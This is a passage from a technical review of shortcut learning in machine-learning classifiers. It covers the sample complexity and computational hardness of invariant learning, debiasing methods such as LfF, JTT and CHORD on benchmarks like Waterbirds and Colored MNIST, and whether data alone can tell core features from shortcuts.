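Finding the core features means choosing a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which takes k(d − k) numbers to specify. With n examples from each of E environments, Zhou and colleagues give the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee, as proportional to

k(d − k) / (nE).

The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true subspaces. The rate is the usual one for estimating that many numbers from nE examples. It applies only if γ stays above a fixed minimum, noise and correlations are bounded, and the measure of invariance worsens quadratically as the estimate moves away from the true subspace. Zhou and colleagues assume these conditions rather than deriving them, and the estimator that achieves the rate may be too slow to use.

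The cost of small differences appears in their result for the model with varying slopes. The critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where C depends on the noise and the correlations. With fewer than half of n* examples, every method has a large error for some distribution in the model. With more than twice n*, some method has an error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nEγ²). The result requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least a fixed multiple of γ², so every shortcut direction must vary by a comparable amount.

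Suppose there are 2 core dimensions, 4 shortcut dimensions and 5 environments, which is the minimum number of environments for the full condition. The theorem doesn't specify C, so the table uses 100 as an illustration.

| γ | Critical examples per environment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 16,000 | 80,000 |

Halving γ halves the difference that must be detected, which takes four times as many examples because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For developers with a γ of 0.1, finding environments that differ twice as much would have the same benefit as quadrupling their dataset.

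Zhou and colleagues conclude that the number of environments matters less than how different they are. This is reasonable once there are enough environments to vary every shortcut direction, because doubling their number at the same γ then halves the examples needed from each but leaves the total in the formula unchanged. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, finds a similar trade-off for ordinary training on several domains, except that each domain needs a minimum number of examples however many domains there are. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports that, in linear regression simulations, its method identified the exact set of core features more often as differing environments were added, while pooling all the data helped little.

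### Enough data, but perhaps not enough time

Even if the data determine the core features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single core direction that an exhaustive search can find from a number of examples polynomial in the problem's size, but the search has to try exponentially many directions. They show that if a certain other problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the core direction from that much data.

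In that other problem, each example is a long list of numbers, and its label depends only on a hidden combination of a few of them. The assumption is that the data contain enough information to identify the combination but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. Zhou and colleagues add one number to each list, a shortcut whose slope varies between environments, and two environments are enough for the construction. An algorithm that recovered the core direction would also reveal the hidden combination.

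This result is conditional, and it concerns specially constructed worst cases, not typical datasets. It assumes a hard problem with certain properties but does not prove that any specific problem has them. The planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, motivates this assumption. Researchers widely believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from it, and they show that a similar-looking problem with Gaussian data is easy.

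The construction is also weak evidence of how hard it is to remove shortcuts. The shortcut has its own place at the end of the list, and its link to the label visibly changes, so a fast algorithm could discard it. Finding the core feature in the rest of the list is the hard part, and it would be just as hard without the shortcut.

Gu and colleagues address invariance more directly. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide, given the exact variances and covariances in two environments, whether any set of features has the same non-zero best linear predictor in both. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would therefore also solve a huge class of problems that are widely believed to have no such algorithm. The task remains hard when the core features are identifiable and when all the wrong predictors differ greatly between environments. This is also a worst-case result, but it rests on a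 standard assumption.

Both groups also describe easier cases. For example, a fast algorithm can test the features one at a time if correlation with the label varies noticeably between environments for every shortcut feature but for no core feature. The number of examples needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

### What the experiments support

Zhou and colleagues' artificial data had 20 features, 4 of them core, and usually four environments. Exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. This shows that fast methods can use more data than necessary, but it doesn't test the hardness theorem, because the data did not come from the theorem's construction. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%.

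With 16 shortcut features, the condition that every direction varies would require 17 environments. The experiments therefore succeeded outside the conditions of the main theorem, probably because the methods only had to choose 4 of the 20 features, which leaves 4,845 possibilities instead of a continuous range.

The results on images are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST with 2,000 training images, raising the difference between environments from 0 to 0.8 improved IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training, which ignores environments, also improved, from 54% to 76%. IRM's advantage was 7 points when the environments gave it no information and 8 points when they were very different, so most of the improvement can't be due to invariant learning.

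For CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers created "high diversity" by reducing the shortcut's shared bias from 0.9 to 0. A weaker shortcut should help any method, so these tests don't isolate the effect of differences between environments. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% with ordinary training and from 74% to 86% with IRM, which reduced IRM's advantage from 6 percentage points to 2.

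### Checking the environments before training

Zhou and colleagues propose a check of environment diversity that needs no shortcut labels. Developers train a network in the ordinary way and take the features from its second-to-last layer. For each feature, they calculate its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest correlation from the highest. The median of these ranges is the diversity estimate. If it is small, Zhou and colleagues advise looking for more varied environments before collecting more examples from similar ones. If it is large, developers can use it in place of γ in the formula for n* to judge whether they have enough data.

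In the Colored MNIST experiments, the estimate was 0.12 when the environments did not differ and 0.45 when they differed a lot. Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a rough guide and give no cut-off for "small".

Sampling noise alone can produce such values. With four environments of 100 photos each, a feature unrelated to the label would typically have a range of about 0.2. Developers could estimate this noise level by randomly reassigning the photos to environments and repeating the calculation.

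The median can also hide the most important case, in which most features vary between environments but one shortcut is equally strong in all of them. The estimate will then be high, even though invariant learning will still treat that shortcut as a core feature.

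## When can a model's own mistakes reveal the conflicting examples?

A model that relies on the background gets the 50 conflicting photos wrong, so developers can use its mistakes to find those photos without shortcut or environment labels. They can deliberately train such a model, called a bias-capturing model. When they then train the model they want to use, they give more weight to the photos the first one got wrong.

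### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues developed an early version of this approach, Learning from Failure (LfF). It trains two networks side by side on the same batches of examples. The first is the bias-capturing model, and its loss is the generalised cross-entropy

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With a larger q, an example's influence on the weights is p^q times its influence under the ordinary loss. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it learns first.

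This amplifies a pattern that Nam and colleagues saw in networks that rely on a shortcut. The loss on aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only after the network has fit the aligned ones.

The second network is the debiased model. It uses the ordinary loss, but LfF multiplies each example's loss by the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

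where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. Suppose the biased network has learned only how often each animal appears on each background. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for an aligned photo, which is a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 for a conflicting photo, which is a loss of 3.0. If the debiased network's loss is 0.5 on both, the conflicting photo gets a weight of 3.0/3.5, or 0.86, and the aligned photo gets 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Together, the 50 conflicting photos then have about a third of the total weight instead of a twentieth.

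That share depends on the biased network's confidence as well as on the data. If the network gave the background's usual animal a probability of 99% instead of 95%, the conflicting photos would have about 70% of the weight, more than in a balanced dataset. LfF can therefore overcorrect. In one test by Kuang and colleagues, a network trained with LfF labelled 66% of the conflicting digits correctly but only 57% of the aligned ones, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

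On the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, LfF raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 77.6% to 85.4% when 95% of the training images were aligned, and from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% were. Group DRO, which uses shortcut labels during training, reached 84.5% and 59.7% in the same two settings.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure, known as JTT:

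1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These form the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set a fixed number of times, and train a new network on the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way.

If the first network used only the background, the error set would be exactly the 50 conflicting photos. Training must stop early because a large network eventually fits every training photo, which would leave the error set empty.

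Real error sets are much more mixed. In Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply that more than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. The first network probably misclassified them because all waterbirds are rare in the training data.

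Removing these aligned images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT corrects for rare labels as well as for the shortcut. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so JTT's success depends on the mixture of groups in the error set, not on the particular images.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI. LfF scored lower than JTT on all three. Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell with JTT, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

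The error set also has to stay fixed for long enough. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the set with the new network's mistakes every 10 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. They leave the reason open, but a plausible one is that a network's mistakes stop revealing the shortcut once the network relies on it less.

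### When do early mistakes point to the shortcut?

Both methods need a network that learns the shortcut before the core feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, work out when this happens in a two-layer network. Very early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Let a be the squared strength of the animal feature in the input and b that of the background. Apart from noise and a factor that grows with training time, the network's output in favour of "cow" is

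- 500a + 450b for a cow on grass, and
- 500a − 450b for a cow on sand.

The 500 is the number of cows, and the 450 is the number of cows on grass minus the number of camels on grass. The network mislabels cows on sand only if 450b is greater than 500a, which is much like the earlier condition for the linear model.

The formula also shows why the number of examples with the shortcut matters. In the dataset with the photographer's marker, 95 cows and 5 camels have the marker, so it contributes 90b instead of 450b. The marker predicts the label as well as grass does, but the network initially learns it a fifth as fast. The network would misclassify the marked camels only if b were more than 5.6 times a.

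Wrong labels can produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose 5% of the labels in the cow and camel dataset are wrong, at random. A classifier that uses only the background then disagrees with the label on about 95 photos. Half of these are conflicting photos with correct labels, and the rest are aligned photos with wrong labels. Giving all of them more weight also trains the second network on wrong answers. If mislabelled examples outnumber conflicting ones, most of the extra weight goes to the mislabelled examples.

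LfF cannot avoid this problem. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) note in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that researchers use generalised cross-entropy to keep networks from fitting wrong labels, and LfF relies on this loss treating conflicting examples as if they were mislabelled. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that examples can also have a high loss because they are intrinsically difficult, such as an image of a half-hidden cow. And if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, the bias-capturing model learns the core feature instead, a problem covered in the next section.

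### Weaker and rarer shortcuts

Kuang and colleagues tested LfF on four versions of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. In the usual version, each colour appears with its own digit 98% of the time. In the second, only one colour has such a link. In the third, all ten colours do, but each appears with its own digit only 50% of the time. The fourth has no link between colour and digit. The table gives accuracy on conflicting examples, except in the last row, which gives average accuracy. The last column is for Debias in Destruction, their modified version of LfF.

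| Link between colour and digit | Ordinary training | LfF | Modified LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours, 98% | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One colour, 98% | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.5% |
| Ten colours, 50% | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helps only in the first row. Its accuracy changes fairly little from row to row, while ordinary training gets much more accurate as the shortcut becomes weaker or rarer. A developer who applied LfF as a precaution to data without a shortcut would lose 24 percentage points of accuracy.

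Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to neutral examples, which by their count make up nine tenths of the images in the second version. The bias-capturing network has to learn the digits' shapes to label these images, and its loss on them then becomes small. If that loss is 0.05 and the debiased network's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.09, the same as for an aligned example. LfF therefore gives little weight to images that contain good evidence about the digits and no misleading colour. The weights that Kuang and colleagues recorded during training were indeed low, and LfF's accuracy on the neutral images was 63.7%, compared with 90.3% for ordinary training.

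This can't be the whole explanation, because the third version also has no neutral examples when counted the same way, and LfF did badly there too. A broader explanation covers all three failures. Whenever the bias-capturing network learns the core feature along with the shortcut, its loss is low on every easy example, so the debiased network trains mostly on unusual or badly written digits.

Kuang and colleagues describe the second and third versions as having low prevalence, but prevalence depends on the threshold for bias magnitude. If the ten colours are equally common, a colour with a 98% link has a bias magnitude of about 3.2 and a colour with a 50% link has 0.37. The nine other colours in the second version have 0.29, because they almost never appear with the digit that belongs to the first colour. At the threshold of 0.1 from the survey of real datasets, all three biased versions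 would have a prevalence of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the first, second and third versions would have prevalences of 1, 0.1 and 0. The experiments also used the methods' original default settings. Those methods were developed on strongly biased data, so different settings might have reduced the damage.

MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a strongly predictive word, gives some evidence from real data. Worst-group examples were only 2.2 times as common in JTT's error set as in the training data, compared with 16 times in Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues still found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points, but in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%.

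### Destroying the core feature first

Debias in Destruction changes only the bias-capturing network's inputs. Before training it, developers alter the examples so that it can't learn the core feature. For digits, they cut each image into squares and shuffle the squares, which destroys the shape but leaves the colour. The bias-capturing network then does badly on neutral examples, so these examples keep a high weight. The debiased network trains on the intact images.

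With the modification, LfF came close to ordinary training or beat it on every version of Colored MNIST, although it gained only 1.3 points where it already worked. The gains were smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which the shortcut is a type of image damage such as blur. When damage and label were not linked, the modification raised LfF's average accuracy from 52.0% to 57.3%, still well below the 67.9% from ordinary training. Kuang and colleagues suggest that shuffling did not fully destroy the core feature, since texture and colour also help identify objects.

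The same change raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI, though the MultiNLI result was still slightly below that of ordinary training.

For this, developers need to know the core feature and how to destroy it while leaving the shortcut intact, but they don't need to know the shortcut. Kuang and colleagues converted the CelebA photographs to greyscale because the task is to recognise hair colour. For text, they shuffled the words, assuming that the meaning depends on word order and the shortcut on single words. Shuffling squares of the cow and camel pictures would keep the grass or sand visible, but also patches of hide. If the shortcut were a shape, such as the metal token in the X-rays, shuffling could destroy it along with the core feature.

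### When some groups never occur

Like reweighting with known groups, these methods have no examples to use when a group is empty. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task is to name the object's shape, and colour is the shortcut. In training, each shape appears in only some of six colours, while the test set contains every combination equally often. For example, the training set might include red cubes and blue spheres, while blue cubes appear only in the test set.

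| Colours seen with each shape | Share of test images with familiar combinations | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of ordinary training and JTT roughly equals the share of familiar combinations, as it would if the network labelled those correctly and failed on almost all the others. JTT had no mistakes on blue cubes to learn from. Even the true colour labels did not help group DRO.

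The last column is Tsirigotis and colleagues' method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It first trains a network on the images without their labels (self-supervised learning). A linear classifier on top of this network serves as the bias-capturing model. While training the debiased network, the method adds a bonus to the scores of labels that usually go with the biased model's prediction. For example, if 95% of the photos that the biased model calls cows are cows and the rest are camels, "cow" gets an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, over "camel". The debiased network has to learn only what the bonus doesn't already account for, and developers remove the bonus when they use the network.

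Tsirigotis and colleagues got much better results on MPI3D when they replaced the biased model's predictions with the true colours, whereas the difference on the other datasets was small. The large gains from uLA on MPI3D are therefore not evidence that the biased model found the shortcut. The researchers attribute these gains to the self-supervised training.

### The labels needed for choosing settings

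LfF and JTT don't use shortcut labels in training, but their published results depend on such labels for choosing settings. Both methods need a learning rate, regularisation strength and training length, and JTT also needs a stopping time for the first network and a number of copies of the error set. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the group of every validation example. They also report results with settings chosen by average accuracy.

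| Dataset | Settings chosen by | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | average accuracy | 44.1% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | worst-group accuracy | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | average accuracy | 24.4% | 40.6% |

Without group labels, almost all of the benefit disappears, because choosing settings by average accuracy favours those that let the network keep using the shortcut. A small number of labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues used only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with about half as many. However, labelling even a small set requires someone to already know what the shortcut is.

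Developers who have a validation set with group labels can also use it for training. In Li and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining on such data reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, well above JTT on both. JTT therefore makes the most sense when the labelled set is large enough to compare settings but too small to train on.

To choose settings without group labels, Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation examples by true label and biased prediction, as if the prediction were the shortcut, and average the accuracy across these inferred groups. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this estimate correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on the balanced test set, compared with 0.69 when the bias-capturing model was an ordinary network trained on the labels. An ordinary network may fit all its training data, in which case its predictions reveal little about the shortcut. With settings chosen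 this way, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA.

### Signals other than early mistakes

Yang and colleagues use their theory to replace mistakes with a more sensitive signal, the network's outputs early in training. According to the formula, the outputs for a cow on grass and a cow on sand differ by 900b even if the network labels both correctly. Their method, SPARE, therefore clusters the outputs within each class after one or two epochs and samples more often from the smaller clusters. On Waterbirds, JTT assigned many more conflicting images to the majority group than SPARE did.

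On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still used group labels to choose between the first and second epoch. For a collection of ImageNet photographs without known shortcuts, they looked at the clusters from a few early epochs. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects and often mislabelled frogs as insects.

Separating difficult examples from conflicting ones requires a second score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes one way to get it, using two networks. The first trains with extra weight on the examples it already fits well, so it learns mainly the shortcut. The second then learns what the first leaves unexplained, much as in uLA. An example's average loss while the first network trains measures how little the shortcut helps with it, and its average loss while the second trains measures how hard its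 core feature is to learn.

The method uses both scores to select a tenth of the training data, and an ordinary network trained on that tenth reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. Selecting the tenth that scored highest on a standard difficulty measure gave 88.1%. On UrbanCars-B, a dataset of cars in front of urban or country backgrounds, the difference was much larger, 84.3% compared with 28.5%.

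Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for conflicting examples after training has finished, so developers don't have to find the right moment to stop. By then the loss is close to zero on all examples, so the method blurs each training image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. In Waterbirds, the prediction changed for about 70% of the conflicting images but only 7% of the landbirds on land and 4% of the waterbirds on water. The method flagged 462 images, 169 of them conflicting. Training a new network with equal weight on flagged and unflagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups.

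Kumar's explanation is that the network has memorised the conflicting images through fine details, which the blur removes. The blur may instead hide the bird more than the background, so that the network relies on the background. It would then classify a blurred waterbird on land as a landbird even if it had memorised nothing. If this second explanation is right, the method works only when the shortcut survives blurring better than the core feature, and it would probably miss a faint watermark. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because it covers only one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur.

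*Let Samples Speak* (2025) also examines a trained network, but uses its internal features. It averages these features within each class and looks for examples far from their own class's average. The supporting theorem assumes a strong shortcut. If the shortcut is weaker, a cow in an unusual pose might be further from the average cow than a cow on sand is.

Li and colleagues try to filter out such cases by using other networks. Their method, CHORD, first finds the examples whose features are closer to another class's average than to their own class's. It repeats this with the features of several networks that other developers trained for different purposes, so each network gives a way to split every class in two. CHORD tests a split by shrinking the original network's features to reduce the difference between the two parts. It then retrains the last layer, giving extra weight to the examples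 that this shrinking moved back to their own class.

On CelebA, adding the other networks raised worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1%. Replacing their splits with random ones lowered it to 75.3%, so the networks contribute useful information. On recordings of emotional speech, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0%, averaged over five ways of grouping the speakers, without lowering average accuracy.

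The table compares worst-group accuracy on the two most common benchmarks.

| Method | Sign of a conflicting example | Group labels for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | high loss of a biased network | yes | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | early mistake | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SPARE | early output in a small cluster | yes | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | distance from class average | no | 91.1% | 84.3% |
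| Kumar | prediction changes after blurring | no | 80.8% | |
| CHORD | distance from class average in several networks | no | 93.1% | 89.1% |

The newer methods no longer seem to need group labels for tuning, but the Waterbirds figure for CHORD is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Li and colleagues look for conflicting examples and retrain the last layer on the validation set rather than the training set. In Waterbirds, that set is balanced, so retraining on it would remove much of the shortcut even if the method found no conflicting images. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, so the result there is more informative.

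Differences of a few points between papers also mean little, because the papers start from different networks. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Kumar reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, Yang and colleagues report 62.6%, and Li and colleagues list 72.6%. Results for the same debiasing method can differ even more. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% of images aligned, *Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* lists a worst-group accuracy of 77.0% for LfF, while Yang and colleagues report 0%.

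## Can the shortcut be told from the core feature by the data alone?

A bias-capturing model is only useful if it learns the shortcut. If it learns the core feature instead, it makes mistakes on examples where the core feature is misleading, and giving those examples more weight pushes the second network towards the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone are not enough, in general, to tell which of the two features the first model has learned, even if the dataset is unlimited and contains many conflicting examples.

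### Two stories behind one dataset

Their example follows the two-colour version of Colored MNIST. An image's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time, and its colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced such images, each with two environments of equal size.

In the first story, shape is the core feature. The label matches the shape with 75% probability in both environments, and the colour then matches the label with 80% probability in one and 90% in the other. In the second story, colour is the core feature. The label matches the colour with 85% probability in both environments, and the shape then matches the label with 80% probability in one and 70% in the other. The table gives the share of images in which each feature matches the label.

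| | Both agree | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core, environment 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shape is core, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Colour is core, environment 1 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Colour is core, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Either story, environments pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

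The last row is the same in both stories because the varying probabilities average 85% for colour in the first and 75% for shape in the second. The share of images in which both features agree is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 either way. More images would only give a more precise estimate of the same four numbers.

Environment labels would distinguish the two stories. In the first, shape would agree with the label in 75% of the images in each environment, while colour would agree in 80% and 90%. In the second, colour's agreement would stay at 85% and shape's would vary. IRM and similar methods use this difference. For regression, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* lists conditions under which environments are enough to tell core features from shortcuts: leaving out a core feature and adding a shortcut must each disturb the invariance, and no shortcut may exactly compensate for a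 missing core feature.

Lin and colleagues' theorem extends the example to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels. They define core features as the direct causes of the label, and show that some other process, with at least one shortcut among its core features, generates the same distribution. The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in either order:

P(core) P(Y|core) P(shortcut|Y, core) = P(shortcut) P(Y|shortcut) P(core|Y, shortcut).

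The left side describes a process that starts with the core feature, uses it to choose the label, and then adds the shortcut, while the right side describes one that starts with the shortcut.

For the cow and camel photos, the second process might start with somebody picking a landscape and labeling it "cow" for grass or "camel" for sand, making a mistake 5% of the time. They then paste in an animal that matches the label. The label is now about the landscape, and a classifier that looks at the animal is using a shortcut. People reject this explanation because they know what "cow" means, but nothing in the photos or labels rules it out. The theorem guarantees that an alternative process exists, but not that it is plausible.

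### The same methods on both versions

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on images by building MCOLOR, a reversed version of Colored MNIST that follows the second story. In both test sets, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
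| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM, which received the environment labels, did well on both datasets. Training accuracy helps to explain why. It was almost identical on the two datasets for ordinary training (86.4% and 86.3%) and for LfF (76.7% and 76.6%), and similar for EIIL (72.5% and 74.0%). These methods were trained on the same pooled distribution both times and learned much the same rule, so their success depended on the test set. IRM's training accuracy was 71.4% on one dataset and 84.9% on the other because it learned a different rule for each.

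LfF depended mostly on colour in both cases, and EIIL mostly on shape. On MCOLOR, ordinary training beat both debiasing methods.

### Inferring the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes EIIL, a method for data without environment labels. EIIL first trains a reference model, usually in the ordinary way. It then keeps that model fixed and divides the training examples between two environments to maximize the model's IRM penalty. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

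If the reference model uses only colour, the most damaging division puts the images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in another. Red images are then always labelled "high" in the first environment and never in the second. The original Colored MNIST environments differ much less, with red images labelled "high" 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new environments, so IRM treats it as the core feature.

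In Creager and colleagues' tests on Colored MNIST, the inferred environments worked at least as well as the original ones. EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy and IRM with the original environments reached 65.5%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when group DRO had the true groups. The inferred environments for Waterbirds were more useful when the reference model had not finished training, probably because it relied more on the background at that stage.

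EIIL depends heavily on its reference model. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST while colour kept agreeing with the label about 85% of the time. When they flipped more than 20% of the labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level with a reference model programmed to use only colour, but writing that model required knowing the shortcut.

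Lin and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut about 85% on average, EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. When the core feature was right only 80% of the time, making the shortcut the better predictor, EIIL's accuracy was 49.2% and ordinary training's was 25.8%.

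In *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Mishra and Liu (2022) try to make the reference model rely more fully on the shortcut. They infer the environments, retrain the reference model on the larger one, and repeat. They report better results than earlier methods on artificial and real datasets. Retraining can increase the model's reliance on the shortcut if it already relies mostly on it. But if the model relies mostly on the core feature, the larger environment will mostly contain examples where the core feature predicts the label correctly, and retraining will make the model rely on the core feature even more.

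### What side information adds

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses side information Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. This is less demanding than environment labels, because nobody has to know in advance how the data should be divided. The method learns a function ρ(Z) that assigns examples to K environments, and trains the model at the same time:

min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K, of R(w∘Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)].

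As in IRM, Φ is the representation, w the classifier that uses it and R the average loss over all the data. Rₖ is the part of that loss from environment k, and wₖ is a classifier fitted only to that environment. The sum in brackets measures how much a separate classifier for each environment would improve on the shared one. ZIN divides the data into environments so that this improvement is as large as possible, then looks for features that make it small.

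Two conditions on Z determine whether this works. Let C be all the core features together and S any one of the shortcut features.

1. Once the core features are known, no division based on Z gives further information about the label: H(Y|C, ρ(Z)) = H(Y|C) for every ρ.
2. For every shortcut feature, some division based on Z changes how it predicts the label: H(Y|S) − H(Y|S, ρ(Z)) ≥ c for some ρ and some c > 0.

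In the first story about the digits, suppose Z reveals the environment. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data, but an average of 0.595 bits when the environment is also known. Colour, the shortcut, therefore has a penalty of 0.014 bits. Knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits whether or not the environment is known, so shape has no penalty. In the second story, colour has no penalty and shape has one of about 0.010 bits.

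### Why both conditions matter

The proof that the conditions are sufficient compares possible sets of features. By the first condition, the full set of core features has zero penalty. Any set with a shortcut has a penalty of at least δc, where δ allows for the other features in the set. A large enough λ makes this penalty outweigh any gain in accuracy from the shortcut. Leaving out some core features cannot bring the penalty below zero, and it raises the loss because each one contributes information of its own. The full set of core features is therefore the best choice.

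Because the penalty can be small, λ may have to be large. The proof requires λ to be at least about H(Y)/(δc), which is 70 or more in the digit example. The model must also come close to the lowest possible loss, or fitting errors could hide the difference.

The theorem also assumes that adding a feature never makes a shortcut's penalty vanish. This fails if the core feature determines the label exactly, because no uncertainty remains for the environments to reduce. Lin and colleagues expect some noise in most real cases. The main theorem also covers only the choice among already separated features. They extend it to linear mixtures of features, but have no guarantee for networks that must construct their own.

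Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN, though not for every possible method. If the first fails, the core features incur a penalty, and ZIN can discard some of them. If the second fails for a shortcut, that shortcut improves accuracy without any penalty, so ZIN keeps it.

Side information can easily violate the first condition. Suppose a half-hidden animal looks twice as likely to be a cow as a camel. The probability that it is a cow is 67% in a country with equally many cows and camels, but 89% in a country where 80% of the animals are cows. The country therefore helps predict the label even when the model uses only the animal's appearance. The same problem arises if Z is a direct cause or effect of the label.

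In the extreme case, the side information is the label Y itself. ρ could then put all the cows in one environment and all the camels in the other, and every useful feature would appear unstable. An example's position in the dataset is no better if ρ can assign each example separately. EIIL also assigns examples separately, which is why Lin and colleagues count it as a violation. EIIL can still work because it divides the data for one fixed reference model, whereas ZIN looks for the worst division for every candidate model.

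They tested the conditions in a simulation with locations on a square map. The core feature was right 80% of the time everywhere, while the shortcut was right 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other. Only the second coordinate distinguished the halves. The table shows ZIN's accuracy across four test environments.

| Side information | Condition violated | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
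|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | none | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | none | 78.8% | 77.2% |
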